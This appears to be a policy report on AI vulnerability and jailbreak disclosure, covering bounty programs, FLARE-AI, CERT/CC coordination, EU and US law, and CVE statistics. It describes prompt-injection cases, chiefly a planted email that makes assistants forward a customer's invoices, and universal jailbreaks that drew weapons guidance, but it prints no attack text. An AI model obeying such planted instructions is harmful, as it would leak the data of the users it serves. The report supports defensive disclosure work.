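OpenAI has offered more than three times as much for a jailbreak that could help someone make a weapon as for an attack on a customer's agent. This makes sense if OpenAI is trying to prevent the worst possible outcome, but it does less to protect a customer whose invoices are stolen. It is also hard to infer typical rewards from maximum ones. SecurityWeek reported that Google had paid researchers more than $430,000 for vulnerabilities in AI products by October 2025. If Google paid all of it after October 2023, when it published its AI criteria, that averages about $18,000 a month.

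Rewards for jailbreaks have risen quickly. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot answers, although Anthropic said it had already been running one by invitation. In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a maximum of $25,000 in 2025, and the maximum is now $35,000. The increase may mean that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, or that Anthropic worries more about them as its models become more capable.

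### The dispute over jailbreak reports

Google says a reward program is the wrong format for problems with what a model writes. It asks users to report these inside the product and argues that fixing them takes long-term work by people from several disciplines. OpenAI once had a similar policy. In July 2024, it excluded model issues from its bounty program, but it gave researchers a separate form for reporting them and extended its safe harbor to their work.

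Google has a reasonable case for its position. A bounty works well when a report identifies one fault, the vendor fixes it, and later reports of it count as duplicates. With jailbreaks, no clear line separates a new fault from a duplicate. If a researcher rewords a blocked prompt and it works again, the vendor has to decide whether to pay again.

The most detailed reply is *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety research nonprofit MATS, has found several universal jailbreaks. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for their developers. Both know the reporting process from experience, and people who do this kind of work would benefit from the changes they propose.

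They argue that repairs need not take so long, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. How much a report is worth depends heavily on whether this is true. They also cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. If each jailbreak needed its own repair, paying $35,000 apiece for 100 of them would cost $3.5 million and might leave many more. If a few examples are enough to block them all, the first few reports are worth far more than their price.

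Even if Google is right about payment, it could still offer a channel where researchers can describe a jailbreak and get an answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of Google's in-product tools. A thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe content produced no acknowledgment, and a form for reporting unlawful content came with a warning that Google might take no action. Neither let them explain how a jailbreak worked. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply.

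Anthropic's public policy includes an email address that anyone can use to report jailbreaks, so the claim that researchers outside the bounty programs have nowhere to report the most dangerous ones goes too far. But the policy also puts jailbreaks out of scope, which makes it unclear whether its safe harbor and its promise to acknowledge reports within three business days apply to them. The uncertainty about the safe harbor matters because testing for harmful answers usually breaks a developer's terms of use.

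Researchers can also report flaws to a third party. 0DIN's *Program Scope* describes a bounty, associated with Mozilla, that pays $500 to $15,000 for flaws in generative AI and has a separate category for jailbreaks. It lists models from several developers, including OpenAI and xAI. Researchers who use it rely on 0DIN to inform the developer.

The stronger complaint is about confidentiality. Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak program may not disclose any jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote similar terms from OpenAI that cover all prompts, answers and findings. Anthropic's policy for ordinary vulnerabilities, by contrast, lets researchers report similar flaws to other companies and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Its new program for cyber jailbreaks also has no confidentiality agreement.

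Some secrecy is justified, because a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon may still work on other models after one developer has blocked it. For the same reason, the other developers need to know about the prompt, but researchers can't be sure the current agreements allow them to warn those developers. These agreements also have no end date, unlike a traditional embargo.

Developers also grade the reports themselves. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to decide how much a jailbreak is worth. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to understate severity because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. The two report that developers have contested FAR.AI's severity ratings, but give no figures on how often developers grade too low. Vendors of ordinary software usually grade reports too, but an outsider can check more easily whether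 one customer can open another's mail than whether an answer about biology would really help someone build a weapon.

Liability may make developers less willing to acknowledge reports, even though economists often recommend it to make vendors more careful. If a company records a report and doesn't act on it, someone injured later can use the record to show negligence. A law that gave some protection to companies that logged and answered reports would reduce the temptation to ignore them.

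Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now:

- Confidentiality agreements should still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers should be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They should also be allowed to tell governments and other affected developers.
- Developers should publish their criteria for severe jailbreaks, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
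- Reporting programs should run all year and cover many kinds of harm.
- Developers should regularly share jailbreak data and defenses with each other.

For the longer term, they propose an independent organization that would verify submitters' identities, grade reports by a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund financed by the developers, and report how many jailbreaks each model had and how long fixes took. FLARE-AI is an early step in this direction.

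The first set of changes is cheap. Google, for example, could provide a proper reporting form without paying anyone. The independent organization would be harder to set up, because it would hold a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals and spies would want to steal, and developers would have to pay for figures that might embarrass them. A developer that now answers safety reports with an automated email has little reason to join unless its customers or a government insist.

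## Shared reporting systems and legal duties to report

A developer that answers every report still repairs only its own products. Suppose an email that makes one assistant forward invoices also works on five assistants from other vendors. If a researcher tells only the first vendor, which then adds an approval step, customers of the other five are still exposed. Lauren McIlvenny, a technical director at the institute that runs CERT/CC, told Carnegie Mellon University that people who find a flaw in one system usually don't check whether other vendors share it.

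A vendor that receives a flaw report has little reason to pass it on, because the warning would mostly help its competitors, so researchers are left to notify other organizations themselves. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

### A referee and a coordination center

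In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed a process called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. A vendor publishes a detailed description of what its model is for, researchers report behavior that departs from that description, and an independent panel settles disputes. Without the panel, the vendor would both write the description and judge the reports, so it could dismiss almost anything as outside the model's purpose.

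Organizers tried the process in 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference, with hundreds of participants. According to *FLARE-AI*, participants received a description of the model's intent and scope, wrote reports with statistical evidence, and could take disputes to a panel. The conditions were favorable. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed the model, OLMo, had agreed to take part, and because anyone can download OLMo, everyone could run the same version. The event also rewarded reports that showed a need to change the model's documentation, which is much easier than changing the model. A panel would find disputes harder to settle with a vendor that hadn't agreed to take part and could alter its hosted model during the dispute.

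In March 2025, 34 researchers proposed a fuller system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarizes its three parts: a standard report, legal protection for researchers, and a Disclosure Coordination Center. The report lists the system, the time, the policy the flaw violates, and the steps to reproduce the flaw. If the flaw concerns what a model writes, the researcher should also say how often the bad output appears.

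The Center would pass each report to everyone who might have to act, including model developers, the services that host models, and companies that build applications on them. It would also decide how long to keep sensitive flaws from the public and handle requests for more time. Longpre and Appel acknowledge that listing everyone who might need a report is difficult, since companies often don't say whose models they use. The proposal doesn't give the Center the power to make companies disclose this.

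### Twelve reporting systems compared

FLARE-AI, which many of the same people developed, links organizations that already receive reports instead of starting a new center. Its developers first compared 12 reporting systems. Four belonged to AI companies (two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google). The rest included CERT/CC, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Mozilla's 0DIN, and public databases such as the AI Incident Database. The developers identified five problems and gave FLARE-AI a feature to address each.

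| Problem | Finding | FLARE-AI's feature |
|---|---|---|
| Channels are hard to find | Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels | A page that explains 15 systems |
| Scope is unclear and categories don't match | Google defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its bounty program | Accepts every kind of flaw except illegal sexual material |
| Forms ask for different information | Forms have between 7 and 53 fields | Six required fields and up to 30 in all |
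| Reports stay where they arrive | There is little evidence that developers share them with competitors | Sends one report to several recipients |
| Researchers get little guidance on illegal material | One system of 12 advises on child sexual abuse material | Stops the report and names the proper authority |

Only 3 of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Most recorded the model's name but little about how the reporter had accessed it. Developers often need to know how, because a fault may appear in only one of the places where people use a model. Someone may use Claude, for example, on Anthropic's website, through a programming interface or inside another company's coding tool.

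Between June and August 2025, the developers of FLARE-AI consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, mostly in North America and Europe. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI companies. People who file reports wanted a short form, while people who receive them wanted more detail. As a compromise, the FLARE-AI form shows further questions only when earlier answers make them relevant.

Some security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. They identified confusing terms and missing options, which the developers corrected. The tests didn't measure whether more people would report flaws or whether vendors would fix them sooner, and the paper leaves both questions to future research.

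### One report from the form to CERT/CC

Suppose a researcher finds that the invoice trick works on three email assistants. She sends the planted email 300 times from her own test accounts, and the assistants forward the invoices 6 times.

FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions. She answers that the flaw hasn't yet caused harm as far as she knows, that someone with bad intentions could use it, and that it doesn't involve child sexual abuse material. Her answers make this a vulnerability report, so the form includes questions about attackers and skips those about victims.

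She then names the three assistants. She doesn't know whose model two of them use, so she selects "unknown." She describes the trick, attaches the planted email and enters her 6 successes in 300 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the true success rate is probably between 1 and 4 percent, so an analyst should plan for hundreds of attempts. She also says whether she has published the trick or plans to. Coordinators need to know this to set priorities, but of the 12 systems in the comparison, only CERT/CC's and Google's included this question.

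The form produces a file that other organizations' software can read, and it suggests recipients. She can download the file and send it herself, or choose recipients and let FLARE-AI deliver it. If she chooses CERT/CC, FLARE-AI converts the file to CERT/CC's format and passes it to VINCE, the website CERT/CC has used for vulnerability cases since 2020. After reviewing the report, CERT/CC can look for the same weakness in other assistants, contact the vendors, and issue a CVE identifier and a public note.

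This path can fail in several places. The suggested list can't include the two model suppliers that the researcher couldn't identify. The form also can't ensure that she classifies the flaw correctly. For example, the FLARE-AI paper's sample report describes researchers extracting part of a model through its programming interface. It lists harm as having already occurred, although it also says that testing uncovered the flaw. A recipient that sorts reports by that answer would treat a laboratory result as an attack.

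When FLARE-AI opened to the public on July 1, 2026, Zhu and colleagues called it a demo and said that reports reached only a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. Carnegie Mellon says the link to VINCE has been built, but there seem to be no public figures on how many reports have passed through it or how many repairs followed.

SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026) reports that CISA began replacing VINCE on September 17 with VINCE-NT, which the agency runs itself. Anyone who reports a vulnerability to CISA should now use the new system, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026). It is unclear whether FLARE-AI's link will also move to VINCE-NT. CISA describes VINCE-NT as a tool for vulnerabilities that may receive a CVE identifier, so it is a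 poor fit for most jailbreaks and for many flaws in hosted products.

### Legal protection for researchers

The researcher may breach a vendor's terms of service just by running her 300 tests, before she reports anything. Longpre and Appel note that these terms often prohibit "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection," and that either prohibition, read broadly, could cover ordinary security research. They want vendors to promise safe harbor unless there is evidence that a researcher broke the vendor's published testing rules.

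Such a promise protects her only from the vendor that makes it. To check whether the trick works on three assistants, she needs three promises, and perhaps more from the firms that supply the models. This discourages the tests that would reveal a shared flaw. A vendor can also keep its promise not to sue and still close her account, which would end her research too. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and others, 2024) therefore asked vendors to protect good-faith researchers from suspension as well.

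A vendor cannot promise a researcher immunity from prosecution. Since 2022, US Justice Department policy has directed federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main law against hacking, for good-faith security research. The department can withdraw this policy, which covers tests for security flaws. A researcher who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice might not qualify, although she also seems less likely to be accused of hacking.

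The US executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It has no exception for researchers, but it doesn't make any new conduct illegal, so researchers who have permission should be safe. People who use an AI agent to test a product whose rules don't mention AI face more risk, because they may not know whether they have permission.

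Possessing child sexual abuse material can be a crime even if a researcher keeps it only as evidence. Child-safety experts told FLARE-AI's developers that a reporting form could end up distributing illegal images. Some suggested accepting a separate report that named the affected model but left out the prompts and images, so that other developers would still learn of the problem.

Independent testers have started to write their own rules for what to disclose and when. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a group that tests AI systems, distinguishes security vulnerabilities from "behavioral flaws" such as unreliable answers. Transluce generally gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, which it defines partly by whether a specific and feasible technical fix exists. But it also counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, and developers often have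 no such fix for those.

### Sharing among developers

Developers can also warn each other directly. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement probably helps most with severe jailbreaks, because it focuses on risks to public safety and national security, and the members have staff who can use such warnings. The group didn't include xAI or the small companies that build products on members' models. Outsiders can't see how much the members share.

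Governments have also encouraged sharing but have not so far required it. Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025) describes a CISA guide on how companies could exchange information about attacks on AI systems. In *From bugs to bypasses* (2025), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute proposed adapting vulnerability disclosure and bounties to cover ways around AI safeguards. They cautioned that such programs take work to run and don't replace basic security. Their proposal would give people a recognized way to report jailbreaks, but each developer would still run its own program, so a report of a jailbreak that works on several developers' models could reach only one developer.

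CISA also wants AI developers to take part in the CVE Program, which it funds. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who runs CISA's work on coordinating vulnerability disclosures, said in April 2026 that AI companies "should be better represented" in the program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Her main concern was that AI tools were finding so many vulnerabilities in other software. But a developer that joined as a numbering authority could also issue identifiers for vulnerabilities in its own products, and would have to decide which of its models' flaws should receive one.

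### What EU law requires

Since September 11, 2026, Article 14 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required the maker of a "product with digital elements" to report any vulnerability in it that attackers are actively exploiting. The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Makers must also report severe security incidents that affect their products.

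The Act covers software that a company supplies in the EU and connects to a device or network. It also covers processing on remote servers if the maker is responsible for designing it and the product needs it for one of its functions. A coding assistant that runs on the customer's computer is covered, and so is a chatbot's phone app together with the maker's own servers. A chatbot that people use only through a website probably isn't. If the email assistant comes as an app, the app is covered, but the model that its maker rents from another firm may not be, because the maker didn't design it.

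The duty to report under the Act also begins only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability without the system owner's permission. The researcher's 300 tests on her own accounts don't meet that condition, so the vendor doesn't have to tell any authority about her report. If a criminal then uses the same email to steal a customer's invoices, the vendor must send a warning within 24 hours of finding out, but it may never find out if it doesn't monitor what its assistant sends.

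When more of the Act takes effect on December 11, 2027, makers will need a policy on coordinated disclosure and a contact address for reports. A maker that finds a vulnerability in a component will also have to tell whoever makes or maintains the component. This comes closest to a legal duty to pass on a shared flaw, but it doesn't require the maker to tell others who use the component. For example, an assistant's vendor would have to tell the supplier of a faulty library, but not competitors that use the same library. The Act's fines, which can reach 15 million euros or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, also begin in December 2027. Until then, reporting is compulsory, but the Act itself provides no fine for failing to report.

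The EU's AI Act deals more directly with attacks on models. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities. It mentions poisoned training data and inputs that cause a model to make mistakes. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. An ordinary email assistant isn't high-risk, so Article 15 won't require it to resist planted instructions.

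Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act presumes to pose systemic risk if their training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models with simulated attacks, protect the models and the machines that hold them, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

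| Rule | Applies to | What it requires | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Makers of connected products | Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | September 11, 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13 and Annex I | Makers of connected products | Adopt a disclosure policy and tell makers of faulty components | December 11, 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Resist attacks, including on the model | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
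| AI Act, Article 55 | Models with systemic risk | Test and protect the model, and report serious incidents | August 2, 2025 |

A serious incident under the AI Act involves actual harm, such as a death, major damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. A universal jailbreak that a researcher reports before anyone misuses it doesn't qualify. Both laws therefore require reports mainly after an attack or an injury, while coordinated disclosure aims to fix flaws before either happens. Developers could voluntarily report flaws earlier, but FLARE-AI won't fill in official forms for them because, according to its paper, it isn't a tool for legal compliance.

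### The US clearinghouse

The US order of June 2026 takes a voluntary approach. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury and other agencies 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for "software vulnerabilities," confirm them, and help distribute patches. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the administration named it Gold Eagle and housed it in the Treasury, with support from CISA, the Pentagon, and others.

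The "AI" in the clearinghouse's name refers to the tools that find the vulnerabilities. The order doesn't mention flaws in AI models as something for the clearinghouse to collect, so the name is misleading for anyone hoping to report one. Section 3 of the order does cover models, but it deals with how well they can attack other systems. It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and it rules out using the section to create a mandatory license.

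Under the order's text, the clearinghouse takes only software vulnerabilities. The missing mailbox check qualifies, even though it is in an AI product. The researcher could probably submit the invoice trick if she described it as a fault in the program, which sends mail without the customer's approval. A jailbreak that produces a fraudulent letter doesn't qualify, and usually has no patch to distribute.

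CISA's ordinary disclosure program may be able to cover more AI flaws. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* page cites a legal definition that covers any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help defeat a security control. A safety classifier that blocks dangerous requests could arguably count as a security control, so a way around it would be a vulnerability. But the law refers to vulnerabilities related to critical infrastructure, so CISA could more easily justify handling a flaw in a power company's AI agent than one in a chatbot that writes letters.

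Researchers also get conflicting advice about where to send a report. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley, quotes CISA's guidance to keep using VINCE for traditional disclosure. ExecutiveGov describes Gold Eagle as an additional reporting channel, while GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* says Gold Eagle works within VINCE. According to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, anyone can report through VINCE, anonymously if they like, and Gold Eagle then sorts the reports. The simplest reading is that reports still went to VINCE and Gold Eagle helped CISA process them. This guidance may need updating for VINCE-NT.

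When Gold Eagle launched, SC Media noted that the program coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them, and that the administration hadn't explained how it would protect sensitive data. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the program could help organizations decide what to patch first.

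US law currently requires little reporting of AI flaws. A California law in effect since January 2026 requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Like the EU rules, it mostly covers harm that has already occurred. El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* describes a bill in Congress under which NIST would write standards for reporting AI flaws and keep a central database. The bill would fit FLARE-AI better than the clearinghouse does.

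### Leaks, duplicates and silence

Sending a report to more organizations makes a leak more likely. If each of 12 organizations has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking a report during the embargo, the chance that at least one does is about 11 percent. This risk has to be weighed against the risk of telling only one vendor. A leak is harmful mainly until the vendors have repaired their products, but vendors that never hear about the flaw may leave it open for years, and anyone who experiments with planted emails may find it.

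Reporting a flaw widely is usually better when the recipients can do something about it. The case is weaker for a jailbreak with no known fix, especially one that helps with weapons, because each extra recipient adds risk and may be unable to act on the report. FLARE-AI lowers the risk by sending full details to developers and only public information to incident databases. It also doesn't store reports centrally by default, so attackers can't steal the whole collection from its servers, though they could still steal reports from a recipient that keeps them.

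Duplicates arise partly because reporting is made easier. Security researchers warned FLARE-AI's developers that reports of the same flaw with slightly different prompts could flood the system, and suggested software that compares reports by meaning instead of exact wording. Such software can also merge reports of different flaws that look alike. For example, two planted emails may both steal invoices, one because the assistant sends mail without approval and the other because it loads images from a stranger's website. A vendor that closed the second report as a duplicate would leave the second flaw unfixed.

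The volume of reports is an even bigger concern for the clearinghouse, partly because AI tools now write so many of them. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* quotes Jay Gazlay, who manages vulnerability work at CISA, as saying that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored" and that he needs proof of impact before telling anyone to act. Gold Eagle is preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases and will use AI to sort them. Requiring proof is reasonable at that volume, but it could count against reports of the invoice trick, which fails 98 times in 100. Duplicate reports are useful evidence in such cases, because if five people independently report the same trick within a month, criminals can probably find it too.

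Central reporting helps least when vendors don't respond. FLARE-AI can deliver a report, but it can't make the vendor read it. CERT/CC can publish the vulnerability after its deadline, which works well when customers can install a fix or switch off a feature. It works less well for a hosted assistant that customers depend on and can't change. A public record of how long each vendor takes to reply would put some pressure on the slow ones. Keeping that record would require storing information about reports, and FLARE-AI avoids central storage for good reason. But it could store only the date, the vendor and whether anyone replied, which would show customers which vendors don't respond while revealing little to an attacker.

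## Records of vulnerabilities, repairs and attacks

There seems to be no public record yet of how quickly AI vendors reply to vulnerability reports. The best evidence of how they handle flaws comes from records created for ordinary software, such as CVE lists, bug bounty reports, and catalogs of exploited vulnerabilities. These records cover the code around AI models much better than the models themselves.

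### Counting CVEs in AI products

*Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by the security company Trend Micro, contains one of the longest yearly series. Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues searched 330,239 CVE records for AI keywords and used a language model to check the matches.

| Year | CVEs in AI products | Share of all CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 178 | 0.95% |
| 2019 | 201 | 1.05% |
| 2020 | 194 | 0.98% |
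| 2021 | 539 | 2.42% |
| 2022 | 569 | 2.15% |
| 2023 | 692 | 2.36% |
| 2024 | 1,583 | 3.87% |
| 2025 | 2,130 | 4.42% |

About half of these records concern graphics processors and other hardware, including Nvidia drivers. The number of records grew fastest for the newest kinds of product. CVEs in AI agents rose from 74 in 2024 to 263 in 2025. CVEs in servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced in late 2024 for connecting models to outside tools and data, rose from zero to 95 over the same period.

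Other counts differ widely because they use different rules. For 2024, Girnus and colleagues counted 1,583 CVEs. Security Magazine's *Report finds 1,025% rise in AI vulnerabilities, many tied to APIs* (2025) gives the security company Wallarm's count of 439, and Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) gives 4. Wallarm's 1,025 percent rise implies about 39 CVEs in 2023, while Girnus and colleagues' count rose by 129 percent from 2023 to 2024. Maugeri classified about 1.57 percent of some 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025 as relevant to AI. The figures in the table come to about 3.3 percent of all CVEs for those years, and leaving hardware out of them would probably remove much of the difference.

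In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) arrived at a much lower count for MCP. Their search for "MCP" and "Model Context Protocol" returned 119 records from January 2025 to February 2026. They removed 11 that were duplicates, reserved or rejected, and 72 in which "MCP" stood for something else, such as a chip-packaging method. They also removed eight that mentioned the protocol only in passing and four that were incomplete or unconfirmed. Of the remaining 24, 17 were from 2025, compared with Girnus and colleagues' 95.

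He and colleagues don't claim to have found every case, so their count of 17 is probably too low. The higher count, from Girnus and colleagues, may include errors. They list 102 MCP vulnerabilities since 2018, with 95 in 2025 and none in 2024, so seven seem to date from before the protocol existed.

All these counts mostly omit flaws in the models themselves. NVIDIA argues that CVEs should generally cover applications and frameworks, because it considers memorized training data and susceptibility to misleading inputs to be statistical properties of a model, not vulnerabilities under the CVE definition. The security firm Expel tracks 50 CVEs associated with Anthropic's Claude and says all the relevant exposure is in Claude's agent tools, such as Claude Code.

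The record of an attack may not show that planted text was part of it. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 security advisories on GitHub, a site where developers share code, that mentioned language-model components. The standard weakness labels were familiar, such as code injection and the unsafe loading of stored objects. Two of the researchers read 100 of the advisories closely and found that 18 percent involved prompt injection and 20 percent involved agents with too much freedom to act. Advisories have no field for either problem, so an analyst who counts by label would miss them.

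### What a rising count can mean

The number of new CVEs depends on how many products exist, how many flaws each contains, what share of those flaws people find, and what share of the found flaws get an identifier. If there are 100 products with 20 flaws each, researchers find 10 percent of the flaws, and half of those get a CVE, the total is 100. If the next year there are 200 such products, researchers find 20 percent of the flaws, and three-quarters of those get a CVE, the total is 600, although no product has become less secure. If vendors had also halved the flaws in each product, the total would still have tripled to 300.

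To tell these causes apart, we would need to divide the count by something, or hold something fixed.

| Possible cause | Figure that would help to identify it |
|---|---|
| More products | CVEs per product or per line of code |
| More searching | CVEs per hour of searching or per active researcher |
| Better reporting | Share of known flaws that get a CVE |
| More flaws in each product | Flaws that the same test finds in comparable products each year |

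Nobody seems to publish these figures for AI products as a group. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* analyzed 19,077 code repositories that use MCP, which gives a rough count of MCP products. Girnus and colleagues' 95 CVEs would be about 5 per 1,000 repositories, and He and colleagues' 17 would be fewer than 1 per 1,000. Many of the repositories are probably abandoned experiments. Without an earlier year to compare, we can't tell from either rate whether MCP products are becoming more secure.

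More searching explains part of the rise. The jump from 194 CVEs in 2020 to 539 in 2021 came from Google's audit of TensorFlow, its machine-learning framework. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) counted vulnerabilities in the packages that language-model projects depend on, and its total peaked at 239 in 2021 and then fell, again largely because of TensorFlow. In 2025, the hacking contest Pwn2Own added a category for AI infrastructure, which gave researchers a new reason to search it. Girnus and colleagues take the shift toward application flaws as a sign that attackers are following AI adoption. They may be right, but CVEs record disclosed flaws rather than attacks, and many of the people who disclose them are researchers.

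Changes in reporting also affect CVE counts, especially in 2026. According to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), FIRST, an association of security teams, forecast at midyear that the year's total would be about 66,000, after the count had run 46 percent above its first forecast. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that FIRST attributed the higher count to AI-assisted discovery, a 449 percent rise in GitHub advisories, and a backlog of older vulnerabilities to which the security company VulnCheck was assigning identifiers.

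In *SoK*, a preprint by researchers at NIST and two universities, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) counted 89,749 CVEs from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. If AI products kept their 4.42 percent share, they would account for almost 4,000 of these, more than the 2,800 to 3,600 that Girnus and colleagues had forecast for the whole year. The rise in total CVEs could therefore push AI products past that forecast without any change specific to AI.

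Lbath and colleagues also provide one of the missing denominators, the number of finders, though only for software in general. Among records that name a finder, the number of distinct finders grew by a factor of 2.6, while the number of records grew by a factor of 2.1. Each finder therefore had about a fifth fewer records on average, which suggests that the increase came from more people searching rather than from software having more flaws to find.

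### How many flaws get repaired

*Poster* (Ayala and Garcia, 2025), presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, gives preliminary results from 6,427 reports on huntr, a bug bounty platform for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. After disclosure, 49.5 percent of AI vulnerabilities with an assigned severity remained unfixed, compared with 0.3 percent of vulnerabilities in other software.

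The two groups of reports come from different periods. The reports on other software date from September 2021 to September 2023, and the AI reports from September 2023 to February 2025, after the company Protect AI had bought huntr and turned it into a program for AI projects. When the study ended, the developers of the other software had had at least 17 months to fix their flaws, while some AI developers had had only weeks. Huntr may also have changed which reports it published. A repair rate of 99.7 percent is suspiciously high, since developers fixed only 93 percent of the flaws that Google's Project Zero reported from 2019 to 2021, even though Project Zero enforces its deadlines.

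Ayala and Garcia think the gap reflects how complex AI patches are. That explanation fits some flaws. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a study of developers' discussions on GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found that security problems in models and data often lack concrete solutions. But the most common weakness in the huntr reports was path traversal, which programmers have known how to prevent for decades. In path traversal, a request causes a program to open files outside its permitted folder.

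A shortage of people to fix the flaws seems a more likely explanation for many of these cases. Huntr paid more for AI reports than it had for others, which presumably attracted more of them, and many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. Huntr also pays developers for repairs, so a lack of money can't fully explain these cases. A fairer study would follow AI and non-AI reports from the same months and compare the share repaired within, say, 180 days.

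*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) classed 33 cases, or 62.3 percent, as getting high-priority repairs. In another nine, the developers replied but didn't repair the flaw. Repairs took 37.3 days on average. The unrepaired flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended, so their final exposure will be longer.

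The way a flaw is reported also seems to affect whether developers fix it. Lbath and colleagues compared programs that report flaws in all kinds of software. Developers had fixed 58 to 94 percent of the flaws reported by programs that selected their findings carefully, but only 5 to 26 percent of those that outsiders reported in bulk. Low repair rates for bulk reports predate AI-assisted searching. From 2019 to 2023, developers fixed 26 percent of the flaws reported by Syzbot, an automated system that tests the Linux kernel, within 90 days. The programs examined different software, so the method of reporting can't explain the whole difference, but these results are a reason not to attribute every unrepaired AI flaw to indifference.

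Repair figures for AI companies can also concern their ordinary computers. eSecurity Planet's *One in Three AI Suppliers Has Critical Unpatched Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the security company Black Kite found critical unpatched vulnerabilities at 34.2 percent of 18,160 AI companies, or about 6,200. Black Kite, which sells ratings of suppliers' security, scans their systems from outside. Such a scan can detect an old web server, but it cannot show whether other protections make the vulnerability harmless or whether an email assistant obeys planted instructions. A customer could reasonably question a supplier because of this result, but it does not show that a third of AI products are insecure.

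### What attackers have used

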